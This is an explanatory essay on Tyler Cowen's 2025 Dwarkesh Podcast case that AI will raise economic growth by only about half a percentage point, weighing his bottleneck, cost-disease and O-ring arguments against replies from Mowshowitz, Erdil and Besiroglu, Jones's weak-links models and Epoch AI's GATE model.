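# Tyler Cowen's case against explosive AI growth: the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview and the replies to it

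## What did Cowen claim in the interview?

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok. In *Tyler Cowen - the #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 9 January 2025, Cowen argued that artificial intelligence will not bring explosive economic growth. He expected it to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because people and institutions would be slow to use it.

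Cowen and Patel had recorded the conversation almost three months earlier, before an audience at Progress Conference 2024, held by the Roots of Progress Institute on 18 and 19 October at the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley, California. Progress studies grew out of a 2019 article by Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. They called for a discipline that would work out what progress is and how to get more of it, as Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* recounts. Cowen was therefore arguing that growth would be slow to an audience that wanted it to be faster, and he pointed at the audience when Patel asked him to name the specific bottlenecks.

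The delay before the interview's release matters somewhat for interpreting Cowen's claims. The newest system he discussed on stage was o1. OpenAI announced its successor, o3, a much stronger reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*.

### Half a percentage point and 20%

Growth here means growth of gross domestic product (GDP), which the economist Anton Korinek defined on the Clearer Thinking podcast as the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. Economists quote growth as a yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation, and give the difference between two growth rates in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 2.5% is half a percentage point, although it makes the growth rate a quarter higher.

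Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to an economy that the previous year has already enlarged. At a rate g, output after t years is (1 + g)^t times its starting level, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Small differences in g take a long time to show and large ones very little:

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 30 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 181 |
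| 2.5% | 28 | 210 |
| 5% | 14 | 432 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 1,745 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 23,738 |

Patel opened by asking why AI would not bring explosive growth, which he put at "20% plus". Cowen replied that such growth is very hard to get, with or without AI. About seven minutes in, he said AI would raise growth by "something like half a percentage point a year". He did not give a starting rate at that point, but New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a later keynote in which he had growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%.

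Cowen could be right that AI won't make growth explode even if his forecast of 2.5% growth is wrong. This would be the case at any growth rate between 2.5% and 20%. For example, if AI raised growth to 5% and kept it there, his forecast would be badly wrong, since after 30 years the economy would be about twice the size he expected.

### A low forecast from an AI optimist

Cowen arrived at his number despite a high opinion of AI. He told Patel that AI had progressed faster than he had expected and that o1 impressed him. He had stopped using the economics questions he wrote to test GPT-4 because they had become too easy, and he said he would not be shocked if some model regularly beat human experts in less than three years. He compared himself to Garry Kasparov during his first match against the chess computer Deep Blue, which Kasparov won. In February 2025, on Marginal Revolution, he likened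 reports from OpenAI's Deep Research tool to a week or two of work by a good PhD-level assistant, though he saw no originality in them yet. *The Economist* called him "largely bullish about AI" in a passage he reproduced in his Marginal Revolution post *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

Cowen made the half-point forecast just after Patel described AIs that would be more conscientious than people, work around the clock and write the best report the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ever seen. Cowen said he strongly believed they would be smart and conscientious, and gave the half-point figure in the next sentence. His forecast assumed such AIs would exist, so progress in AI capabilities is not by itself evidence against it.

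He also said that over 30 to 40 years the difference would be "enormous" and would transform the entire world. The gain would be large, but it is hard to call it a transformation of the world. An economy growing at 2.5% a year is about 16% larger after 30 years than one growing at 2%, and about 22% larger after 40. After 30 years, the faster-growing economy is as large as the slower one would be some seven years later.

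Cowen seems to have had in mind a change in what people can buy and do, much of which GDP measures poorly. His example was a drug that would have taken 20 years to arrive and now takes ten, even though it still has to go through clinical trials and regulators. He also pointed to seventeenth-century England, where the economic historian Greg Clark estimates that sustained growth began at only about 1% a year, in the same century as a civil war, the execution of a king and the scientific revolution. Slow growth can therefore accompany upheaval. But then the half-point figure misses most of the transformation, so it is a poor summary of how much Cowen expects to change.

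### Markets, experts and the record of growth

Part of Cowen's case relies on mechanisms such as cost disease, in which the sectors that AI barely improves take a growing share of spending. The rest relies on what investors and specialists expect and on the effects of earlier technologies. He set out both kinds of argument in a nine-point post on Marginal Revolution on 3 February 2025. A copy, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), is on the Effective Altruism Forum.

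In the interview, Cowen began with markets, where real interest rates (interest after inflation) and share prices looked "startlingly normal" to him. The reasoning is that if people expected to be many times richer in 15 years, they would have less reason to save now, and firms would want to borrow heavily to build. Both would push interest rates up. In the post, he added that traders know about AI and artificial general intelligence, so ignorance does not explain the normal rates and prices.

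Prices of this kind are evidence of whether most investors expected an explosion soon, but they are almost no help in judging whether growth in the 2040s will be 2.5% or 4%. Later in the interview, Patel asked Cowen why he did not invest more aggressively if he expected even slightly faster growth. Cowen answered that private owners and venture capital funds might capture much of the coming value before it reached the stock market. This weakened the half of his argument that relied on share prices. If he is right, ordinary share prices would understate what AI is worth, and the argument would have to rely on interest rates alone.

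Among experts, Cowen named Chad Jones, a growth economist at Stanford who had spoken at the conference the day before. Jones thought AI might well speed growth up but did not predict anything very rapid. His later work is similar. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a 2026 paper of his in which AI causes major changes, but their effect on total growth looks modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades. Patel objected that Jones's own model yields explosive growth if the population is ten times larger, and Cowen said he did not accept the model. Cowen was therefore relying on Jones's judgement more than on the analysis behind it.

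Cowen said he trusts the people who build AI to judge what it will be able to do, and thinks most economists and social scientists are "out to lunch" on that question. But he thinks AI people are "basically totally wrong" about how fast a new technology spreads, and there he trusts those who study the subject. He said his view comes from combining the two. This approach is sensible up to a point, but the economists who forecast modest growth may do so partly because they underrate the technology. If so, their forecasts do not tell us much about the strong AI Cowen believes in.

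Cowen's argument from the history of diffusion (the spread of a technology after its invention) is better supported. He predicted a "tough slog" like those of the printing press and electricity, and in the post he wrote that electricity arguably took up to forty years. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* estimates the electric motor's delay at about fifty years. The motor existed in the late 1800s, but it transformed production only after factories changed to accommodate it. The same essay notes that railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because people still needed to haul goods between the station and the farm.

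But Cowen also granted that AI will spread faster than electricity did. He didn't say how much faster, and his forecast depends heavily on that speed. His extra half a percentage point of growth a year adds up to 22% over 40 years. If the same gain arrived in 20 years, it would add about one point a year, and in ten years about two. None of these rates is close to 20%, so slow diffusion is decent evidence against an explosion, but much weaker evidence for his half-point estimate.

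Near the end, Patel returned to the subject and said that he had nothing concrete in mind when he heard the words "diffusion" and "bottlenecks". Cowen told him that people in the Bay Area overvalue intelligence, and that nobody had built a real model showing why diffusion should speed up. Patel outlined one in which AIs make more AIs. Cowen replied that the classical economists Malthus and Ricardo had already considered a workforce that multiplies itself, and had found diminishing returns.

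In the post, Cowen added an argument he had not made on stage, based on how steady growth has been. He wrote that North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet growth has been far from 2% in remarkably few years. He admitted that he could not explain this, and warned anyone else who could not explain it against confidently predicting growth far from that figure. Recent US data fit this pattern fairly well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* shows that between 2002 and 2024, US growth passed 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021.

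The steady growth of 2% a year since 1870, which Jones has documented, is growth in GDP *per person*, as Faster, Please!'s *AI and extreme economic outcomes* explains. Total output grows faster than that whenever the population is growing, and the difference can easily exceed the half a percentage point that Cowen expects AI to add. Growth also showed no lasting rise with electrification, the car or the computer. If that pattern continued, AI would add nothing to growth, so even Cowen's half-point would be a break from the trend.

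### The farmer and China

Patel also asked Cowen to imagine a farmer in 2000 BC who hears that growth will one day be ten or a hundred times faster, and who answers by talking about bottlenecks. Cowen said he and the farmer would agree that it was going to take a long time. Patel then suggested that growth could accelerate sharply without bottlenecks cancelling out the gain. Cowen said he did not know what the word "could" meant, and moved on to interest rates.

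This addresses timing, but Patel had asked about possibility. The farmer would have been right about his own lifetime but wrong about what economies can do. *The Economist*'s long-run figures, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish*, put world growth at 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from then until 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% in the twentieth. Growth has therefore risen nearly thirtyfold, and the steady American growth since 1870 is the record of only one country after its take-off. Cowen can fairly point out that the rise took two centuries, which is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that growth can't go higher.

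China is the harder case for Cowen because its growth was fast and recent. Patel said that China grew about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping came to power, and 15% in some years, and asked where the bottlenecks had been. Cowen first talked about China's present troubles, saying that it was a middle-income country, only a little ahead of Mexico, and the poorest Chinese society anywhere. When Patel pointed out that he had not asked about that, Cowen answered that China had started from an income of around $200 a head.

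That second answer is a good one, because a very poor country can buy machines and copy methods that richer countries have already paid to develop, while a country at the frontier has to invent new ones. China's record does not show that the United States could grow at 10%, and even that rate is only half of Patel's threshold. But it does weaken another part of Cowen's position, the claim that human beings and their institutions are the bottleneck. For decades, a billion people under a far from ideal government put up with an economy that doubled about every seven years.

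Patel pressed Cowen on roughly this point, suggesting that our descendants may look back on us as we look back on the Chinese of thirty years ago. In that case, today's rich countries are also poor compared with what AI might make possible, and they too have catching up to do. Cowen did not address this. He said he greatly admired the Industrial Revolution, noted that growth during it was typically about 1.5%, and added that human beings are not going to change that much.

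### Where the half-point comes from

On stage Cowen gave his figure without explaining how he reached it, and in the post he called it "very much a guess". He thinks standard growth models cannot give a reliable answer, whether the Solow model, which explains growth by capital, labour and technology, or the Romer model, in which researchers produce the ideas that drive growth. AI is partly extra labour, partly extra capital and partly higher productivity, he wrote, but it is most like a piece of Star Trek technology that has fallen into the backyard and that people must learn to combine with everything else they do.

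This lets Cowen dismiss the equations that produce explosive growth, but it also leaves him without one that produces his estimate of half a percentage point. His other reasons, including the O-ring argument he added in the post (the weakest performer sets the level for the whole team), all support an estimate below the very high figures, but none supports 0.5 over 0.2 or 1.5.

He wrote the post after OpenAI had announced o3, and he mentioned that model in it, so the forecast reflected more than what he knew in October 2024. He also wrote that he had seen nothing to contradict it. That was true in February 2025, but it was weak evidence for the forecast, since US growth varies by more than half a point from year to year for ordinary reasons.

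## How could human bottlenecks keep growth low?

Cowen expects AI to improve some inputs to production and leave others much as they are. The inputs that don't improve are bottlenecks, because they limit what the improved ones can add. In the interview and in his February 2025 post, he listed many, including universities, power supply, drug regulators and people who do not want their world to change.

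### Cost disease and the barbershop

He began with cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s in a study of the performing arts. A string quartet still needs four players and half an hour to perform the same piece as two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces far more. As factories raise wages, the quartet has to pay its players more for the same music. Sectors like this become relatively more expensive, and if people keep buying from them, they take a growing share of spending. The growth rate of the whole economy then moves towards that of its slowest-growing sectors.

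In his conversation with Patel, Cowen guessed that government consumption is 18% of the US economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. Adding nonprofits, he put the total at half the economy. The categories overlap, since public schools are part of government consumption and many hospitals are nonprofits, so the true share is probably lower. He doubted that these organisations would use AI well, and thought it would take about 30 years for better users of AI to replace them. He said anyone who disagreed should sit down with a committee planning for AI in the curriculum at a mid-tier state university.

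Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. A barber's pay rises because employers elsewhere are competing for the same people. If AI could supply every barbershop with a thousand times the workers, cost disease would stop. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general problem. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes plentiful, the other four hold production back more, and each extra unit of intelligence adds less.

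The general principle is sound, but with this reply Cowen gave up his original argument. Baumol's mechanism requires labour to be scarce, and Patel's AI workers would end that scarcity. The general version requires some other input that AI workers can neither make nor replace, and Cowen has to say which one. His university committee could use AI and is merely slow to do so, so it is not an example. This slow diffusion holds growth back only until the university changes or its students go elsewhere.

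### Energy, drug approval and public opposition

Energy is a more plausible bottleneck. Cowen saw encouraging signs in nuclear power, but said new supply could take ten years or more and would be a "smidgen" of what Patel's vision required. A power shortage could slow growth a great deal in any one decade, but probably not permanently, because an economy can build power stations, and high electricity prices help pay for them.

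In his post, Cowen supposed that AI produces good drug ideas ten times as fast. The limit would then be how fast the FDA approves drugs. The superb applications that Patel expected from AIs would do little to shorten a trial in which doctors must follow patients for years. But Cowen's example is a bit too simple, because most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI's candidates were better as well as more numerous, the same number of trials would produce more approvals.

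Cowen expected public opposition to grow once AI visibly changed people's lives. He thought it would come more from parents who had prepared their children for a different world than from people who feared doom. He foresaw a "massive fight" and said he had no prediction of how it would go. This is one of his stronger points, because more intelligence would not obviously overcome the opposition. But if nobody knows who will win, the fight is a reason to be less certain about growth, and it does little to support his estimate of half a percentage point.

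Patel also saw a contradiction between Cowen's view and progress studies, whose supporters think better institutions could quickly raise growth. He asked how reforming a research agency could matter if ten billion extra brilliant people would barely affect growth. Cowen answered that most inputs have diminishing returns, and that law, regulation and energy limit what extra people can do. As an example, he had earlier noted that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

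### The O-ring argument

Cowen's post also relies on the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Conversable Economist explains that the model is named after the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Cowen says that in this model the worst performer determines the whole team's productivity, like the weakest defender on a basketball team, whose opponent can keep taking open shots. He expects humans to be the worst performers soon, so that much of the extra intelligence of better models will be wasted on the people who work with them.

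This is closer to a minimum rule than to Kremer's model, in which the qualities of all the steps multiply. Suppose a product takes ten steps, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and that AI perfects nine of them:

| Quality of the ten steps | Output if qualities multiply | Output if only the worst step counts |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

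Perfecting nine of the ten steps multiplies output by about 2.6 under Kremer's rule but adds nothing under the minimum rule. Under Kremer's rule, it also makes the last step more worth improving. Raising one step from 0.9 to 0.95 adds about 0.02 to output when the others are at 0.9, and 0.05 when they are perfect. Kremer's model therefore supports Cowen's claim that one weak human step can spoil a lot of good work, but not the claim that better AI is mostly wasted.

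Either rule applies only while a person still performs one of the steps. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine does not need to collaborate with humans. How large that exception becomes matters more than the choice of rule, because a process that AIs run from start to finish has no human step to slow it.

On stage, Patel noticed a related tension between Cowen's claim that slow sectors hold the economy back and his later claim that progress depends on the quality of the best people and institutions. Cowen replied that Patel was one of the best people and was still frustrated by all kinds of things. When Patel said he would make many more podcasts after the arrival of human-level AI, Cowen joked that he would listen but would be short of time. Listeners' time is in fact an input that AI can't increase.

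### Wages and intelligence

Patel then brought up a post by Tabarrok on how scarce highly intelligent workers are. If one in a thousand of the 164 million people in the US labour force is a genius, the country has 164,000 geniuses to divide among chips, finance and everything else. Patel asked whether bottlenecks would really cancel out the effect of having a thousand times as many.

Cowen disagreed with the post, saying that the wage returns to IQ are "amazingly low" and that very successful people combine high scores on eight or nine traits with determination, a combination that is scarce. But he also accepted that AIs would be conscientious as well as smart, which greatly weakens his reply.

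The wage evidence also has less bearing on AI than Cowen suggests. A wage gap shows how much more an employer will pay for one worker than for another, in an economy with roughly today's supply of both. It leaves out most of a discovery's value to people who never employed the discoverer. It also compares better workers with worse ones, while Patel was asking about the effect of adding *more* workers. If brilliant people produce only slightly more than average ones, a billion AIs of average ability would be nearly as valuable as a billion geniuses. Low returns to IQ would then be a reason to care more about the number of AIs and less about their intelligence.

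### How much can one bottleneck hold back?

A small example shows how far bottlenecks alone can take Cowen. Suppose an economy has two equal sectors, one that AI improves and one that it doesn't. Their outputs are X1 and X2, and total output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/X1 + 0.5/X2).

Both sectors start at 1, so Y is 1. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so when one sector's relative price falls by 1%, people buy only about 0.5% more of its output relative to the other's. Because the elasticity is below one, the two sectors are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

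If X1 rises tenfold and no workers move, Y rises only to 1.82, and the slow sector's share of spending climbs from 50% to 91%, a simple example of cost disease. If X1 becomes unlimited, the term 0.5/X1 vanishes and Y is 2, so unlimited output in half the economy only doubles total output.

That doubling adds 2.3% a year to growth if spread over 30 years, and 7.2% if spread over ten. But the fast sector no longer needs its workers. If they all move to the slow sector and double its output, total output quadruples, which comes to 4.7% a year over 30 years or 14.9% over ten. Growth from this source then ends. So such a bottleneck can rule out *lasting* explosive growth, even when the technology is unlimited.

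Human bottlenecks alone do not bring growth down to Cowen's half a point. An extra half a point a year would leave output 16% higher after 30 years. Even if no workers moved, that would require X1 to rise by only 38%, or about 1.1% a year in the half of the economy that uses AI well. That is very little for someone who expects as much of AI as Cowen does, so slow adoption has to account for much of the difference between his expectations of AI and his growth estimate.

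### More people, more ideas

Patel's strongest theoretical argument drew on the work of Chad Jones, whom Cowen had cited in support of his own view. In Jones's models, growth comes from ideas, which everyone can use at once. A larger population has more researchers, who find more ideas, so it ends up richer per head. Patel counted AIs as extra people, so he took the models to imply explosive growth.

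That overstates what follows from the model. In its usual form, the growth rate of ideas is

g = νR^λ / A^(1−φ),

where R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas, and ν, λ and φ are constants. With φ below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set λ at 1 and the exponent on A at 2.86. With those values, ten times the research effort makes g ten times higher at first, but g falls back as A grows, and A ends up about 2.2 times as high as it would have been. A single jump in population thus gives a burst of growth and a permanently richer world. An explosion needs a feedback loop in which a richer economy keeps adding researchers, which is closer to Patel's later suggestion that AIs would make more AIs.

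Cowen rejected the model for different reasons. He called it too much of a one-factor model and said that the world's effective population has grown greatly while many fields have become no more innovative. But Jones's equation implies disappointing results from a growing number of researchers when φ is below 1, so this evidence supports the model at least as well as it supports Cowen. He also pointed to Renaissance Florence, which produced extraordinary art with about 60,000 people, and this example does show that population size is far from the only thing that matters.

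Cowen was not sure that suddenly doubling the world's labour force would noticeably change growth. But he agreed that a world with a tenth of today's population could not have today's economy and technology. He explained the difference by saying that shrinking can destroy an economy, while growing does not bring proportional gains. Firms do sometimes collapse when they shrink, but this shows only that losing people is disruptive. Patel was asking whether a small world could have reached our technology in the first place. If it couldn't, then a larger population does help an economy grow.

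### Weak links in Jones's later work

Jones has since made a much fuller case for slow growth than the one Cowen could cite in 2024. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it is quite possible that growth will accelerate, but argues that "weak links" will delay the large gains. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Jones went on leave from Stanford in 2026 to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic (SIEPR, *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*).

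The mathematics is in a draft from March 2026. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.3. One reason for such a low figure is that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even as computing power has multiplied. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. For the two-sector economy above, s is one half:

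| Elasticity | Final output (start = 1) | Added growth over 30 years | Added growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.6% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.0% a year | 3.0% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.3% a year | 7.2% a year |
| 0.75 | 8.00 | 7.2% a year | 23.1% a year |

The top row matches a calculation of Jones's, reported by Conversable Economist, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over 30 years, that gain is close to Cowen's half a percentage point a year, so very strong complementarity together with a slow rollout can produce his estimate. But it is a big assumption that nothing else changes, because it means the office workers whom AI replaces produce nothing in their next jobs. If they moved and doubled the output of the other half, even an elasticity of 0.2 would give growth of 2.9% a year over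 30 years.

Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move, and machines also take over research tasks, so new ideas and automation speed each other up. In the slower of the two versions they ran, machines improve relative to people by 3.6% a year, their estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. An earlier draft put output 19% above it, and its abstract appeared in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. In the fast version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve relative to people by 9.5% a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

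Cowen's half-point is above the slow version for the next few decades and far below the fast one. Neither version deserves much trust as a forecast. The fast one starts with growth at 4.2%, well above the actual rate. The slow one depends on the share of tasks that machines have taken over since 1950, which the authors estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If automation went half as fast as the tool reported, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. They call the numbers preliminary. In slides from May 2026, Jones showed growth in the fast version reaching 13% by 2040 and concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly".

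Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks to be automated. If machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people must do the rest, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They suggest that people may keep tasks such as caring for a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten for at least several decades. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) draw the opposite lesson from the same mathematics in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They argue that when tasks are complements, the last ones to be automated are the most valuable, so full automation is hard to imagine without explosive growth.

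Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model makes bottlenecks last too long. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors would have strong incentives to work on whatever was holding everything else back. Jones himself notes in the May slides that weak links earn high returns, which supports this criticism. It is strongest for technical bottlenecks such as wiring a building. In health care and education, high spending has given people an incentive to find better methods for decades, yet costs have kept rising. Incentives alone may therefore do little to relieve bottlenecks caused by regulation or a preference for human care.

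Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that once robots can do general physical work as well as people, the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks stops mattering, and the remaining limits are things like energy. The post forecasts such robots around 2030 and growth of 30% or more by 2040, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when the robots will arrive. By contrast, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement among experts came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

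In a paper that The Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues show that growth can vary widely even when the strength of the bottlenecks stays the same. They use an elasticity of 0.5 in all three of their scenarios and leave out robots. Growth in 2030 is 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%, against 2% without AI. They do not offer these as predictions. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can help with, how widely people use it and how much it saves each time. In the 2.4% scenario, the closest to Cowen's forecast, AI handles about 4% of the work that people did before it arrived, and in the 15.4% scenario about 30%. If AI becomes as capable as Cowen expects, growth will be as low as he forecasts only if people leave most of that capability unused.

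## How did Epoch AI researchers and rationalist writers respond?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and belongs to the rationalist community (an online movement interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI), published a long reply to the interview in January 2025. He could make sense of the half-point forecast only by assuming that AI progress would stall. In that scenario, AI would still improve enormously by the standards of any other technology, but it would stay fairly close to its current form and never become superintelligent (better than people at everything).

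That reading makes the forecast more reasonable, but it doesn't match what Cowen said. He told Patel to expect smart and conscientious AIs and blamed people and institutions for the slow growth. Mowshowitz also guessed that the announcement of o3 had raised Cowen's estimate a little, but Cowen gave the same figure in his February 2025 post.

### The "lump of intelligence"

Mowshowitz called Cowen's argument about diminishing returns to intelligence the "lump of intelligence" fallacy. The name comes from the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work.

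The label is a bit unfair, because diminishing returns do not require a fixed amount of useful thinking. Suppose output is the product of five inputs, each raised to the power of one fifth. Multiplying intelligence by 1,000 while holding the other four fixed multiplies output by about four. Each extra unit does add less than the one before, as Cowen said, yet a fourfold gain over 30 years is growth of 4.7% a year. Stronger complementarity would shrink the gain. But Cowen also has to assume that the other four inputs stay scarce, and Mowshowitz is right to criticize that, because some of the new intelligence could go into designing power stations or running drug trials.

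Mowshowitz thought that Cowen's own expectations of AI implied more growth than he forecast. He accepted that energy was a plausible bottleneck, but replied that the economy would have to grow a lot before reaching it. As a rough calculation, an extra half-point of growth a year makes output about 5% larger after ten years. If labour contributes 60% of output and nothing else changes, AI would have to save the average worker about three hours in a 40-hour week by then. Since that average includes nurses and builders, this would be a respectable result for an office tool, but it would be a poor one for machines that beat human experts.

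Several commenters on the reply defended the population models that Cowen had rejected. One expected a sudden doubling of the population to raise output considerably, after which growth would fall back to roughly its old rate or slightly above it. This is close to what Jones's equation implies. Another claimed that the Solow model yields ever faster growth if an economy can copy its workers. That is wrong, because copying workers lets the economy grow quickly but at a steady rate. Growth keeps accelerating only if the larger economy also finds ideas faster.

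### Two researchers answer Cowen by name

Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI. Most of its work on growth answers Cowen's argument without mentioning the interview. But two researchers who had just left Epoch, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, answered him by name in an interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*. By then they had founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and Patel had invested in it. All three stood to gain if automation proved valuable, although Erdil and Besiroglu had made much the same case in their 2023 review.

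Besiroglu accepted that cost disease exists but objected that it does not yield a numerical forecast. Erdil said a forecast would need to specify the tasks that AI fails to improve, their share of the economy, the elasticity of substitution, and where displaced workers go. Cowen had named the sectors and guessed their shares but had not supplied the rest.

Besiroglu estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip can do. An H100 cost about $30,000. If it could run software as good as a brain, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within months. Reinvesting the earnings in more chips would double the AI workforce, and in time the economy, about once a year.

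The calculation shows how strong the incentive to build AI workers would be, but it is a poor guide to the growth rate because it values every AI worker at today's wage. A billion of them would lower the wage for the work they do, and buying a billion chips would raise the price of chips and electricity. The calculation also assumes software as good as a brain, which Erdil did not expect for decades.

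Besiroglu said that Cowen was not conservative enough about the O-ring model. Because the inputs multiply, output can grow without limit as long as some of the inputs do. Patel suggested that a person in an AI-run firm might contribute nothing, or less than nothing, and so spoil the whole product. Besiroglu asked why such a firm would keep humans involved. This is a good answer for a firm that can choose its workers, but a hospital cannot drop its doctors if the law requires a doctor's signature.

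They had a better reply on diffusion. Erdil pointed out that firms already know how to take on new workers, whereas factories had to reorganise around the electric motor. Even in a difficult job, he said, a recruit becomes productive within about six months. An AI that could fill a whole job would need much less reorganisation than one that helps with parts of it. He thought current systems were spreading slowly because they could not yet fill whole jobs.

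Erdil also explained why China's growth may understate what AI could do. China's workforce did not grow as much as its stock of machines, but with AI both could grow together. In standard theory, adding machines to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns, whereas doubling both machines and workers doubles output, so growth need not slow down. The Foundation for American Innovation criticises this reasoning in *The limits to explosive growth* for relying on models in which an economy can keep accumulating capital without diminishing returns. The criticism is fair if land, energy or human attention stays scarce.

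### How much could regulation hold back?

In their review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth models often produce explosive growth by default once AI can do most or all human work. This result held under changes to several assumptions, including delays in investment. They judged most counterarguments unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

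Erdil told Patel that he found regulation the strongest objection. Countries that restrict AI would fall behind others economically and militarily, so each has a reason to allow it. But the world has avoided human cloning, so coordination is possible. Erdil thought it reasonable to put a 10 to 20% chance on global rules strict enough to prevent explosive growth.

Cowen would presumably put that chance much higher. Erdil's cloning example doesn't settle the matter, since cloning has little economic value and AI could have a great deal. But growth can also stay low without a global agreement. Licensing rules, unions and cautious hospital boards can each slow one sector in one country, and Cowen's case relies mostly on local obstacles like these. International competition would eventually weaken these obstacles, though a country can tolerate an inefficient health system for a long time.

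### GATE

Epoch AI put its view of growth into a working model in March 2025. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links computing power to the wider economy in a loop:

1. The economy invests in chips and data centres, and in research that improves hardware and software. Together these determine how much effective computing power it has.
2. Some of that power trains AI models. Models trained with more of it can automate more tasks.
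3. The rest runs "digital workers" that perform the automated tasks. They combine with human labour, capital and natural resources to produce output.
4. Part of the extra output goes back into chips and research, and the loop starts again.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives a precise rule for the second step. Let C be the effective computing power behind the largest model, T the amount that would automate every task, and Δ the number of tenfold increases between the start of automation and T. Over that range, the share of tasks that AI can do is

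f = f0 + (1 − f0) × (1 − log10(T/C)/Δ),

where f0 is the starting share. Every tenfold increase in computing power therefore automates the same additional share of tasks. The rule guarantees that AI eventually masters everything, so the only open question is when.

Growth of roughly 30% a year became the model's best-known result. Epoch AI gave a wide range, from 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3%. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. To pass 30%, their threshold for explosive growth, AI must automate about 50 to 70% of tasks.

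GATE includes bottlenecks, and the economist Ben Golub praised it in a review for taking them seriously, unlike many technology leaders. But its default bottlenecks are fairly weak. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, against 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model. With GATE's figure, making machines infinitely productive at 30% of tasks and moving the displaced workers to the rest would multiply output by about 2.5 if capital kept pace, which is enough for five years of growth at 20%. For the explosion to last longer, automation must keep spreading.

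Potlogea and Ho also changed the model in three ways meant to slow growth. They made investors uncertain whether AI could ever automate more than 30% of tasks, let AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and stopped displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation. They concluded that cost disease is a weaker constraint than they had thought.

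None of these changes represents the institutional resistance that Cowen stresses. GATE contains no regulators, professional licences or voters, and once AI can do a task, nobody refuses to use it. The paper acknowledges that the model omits rules protecting occupations such as lawyers and judges. The model therefore shows what could happen if society put up no resistance. That makes it decent evidence against the claim that economics alone rules out explosive growth, but it can't show that Cowen is wrong about institutions.

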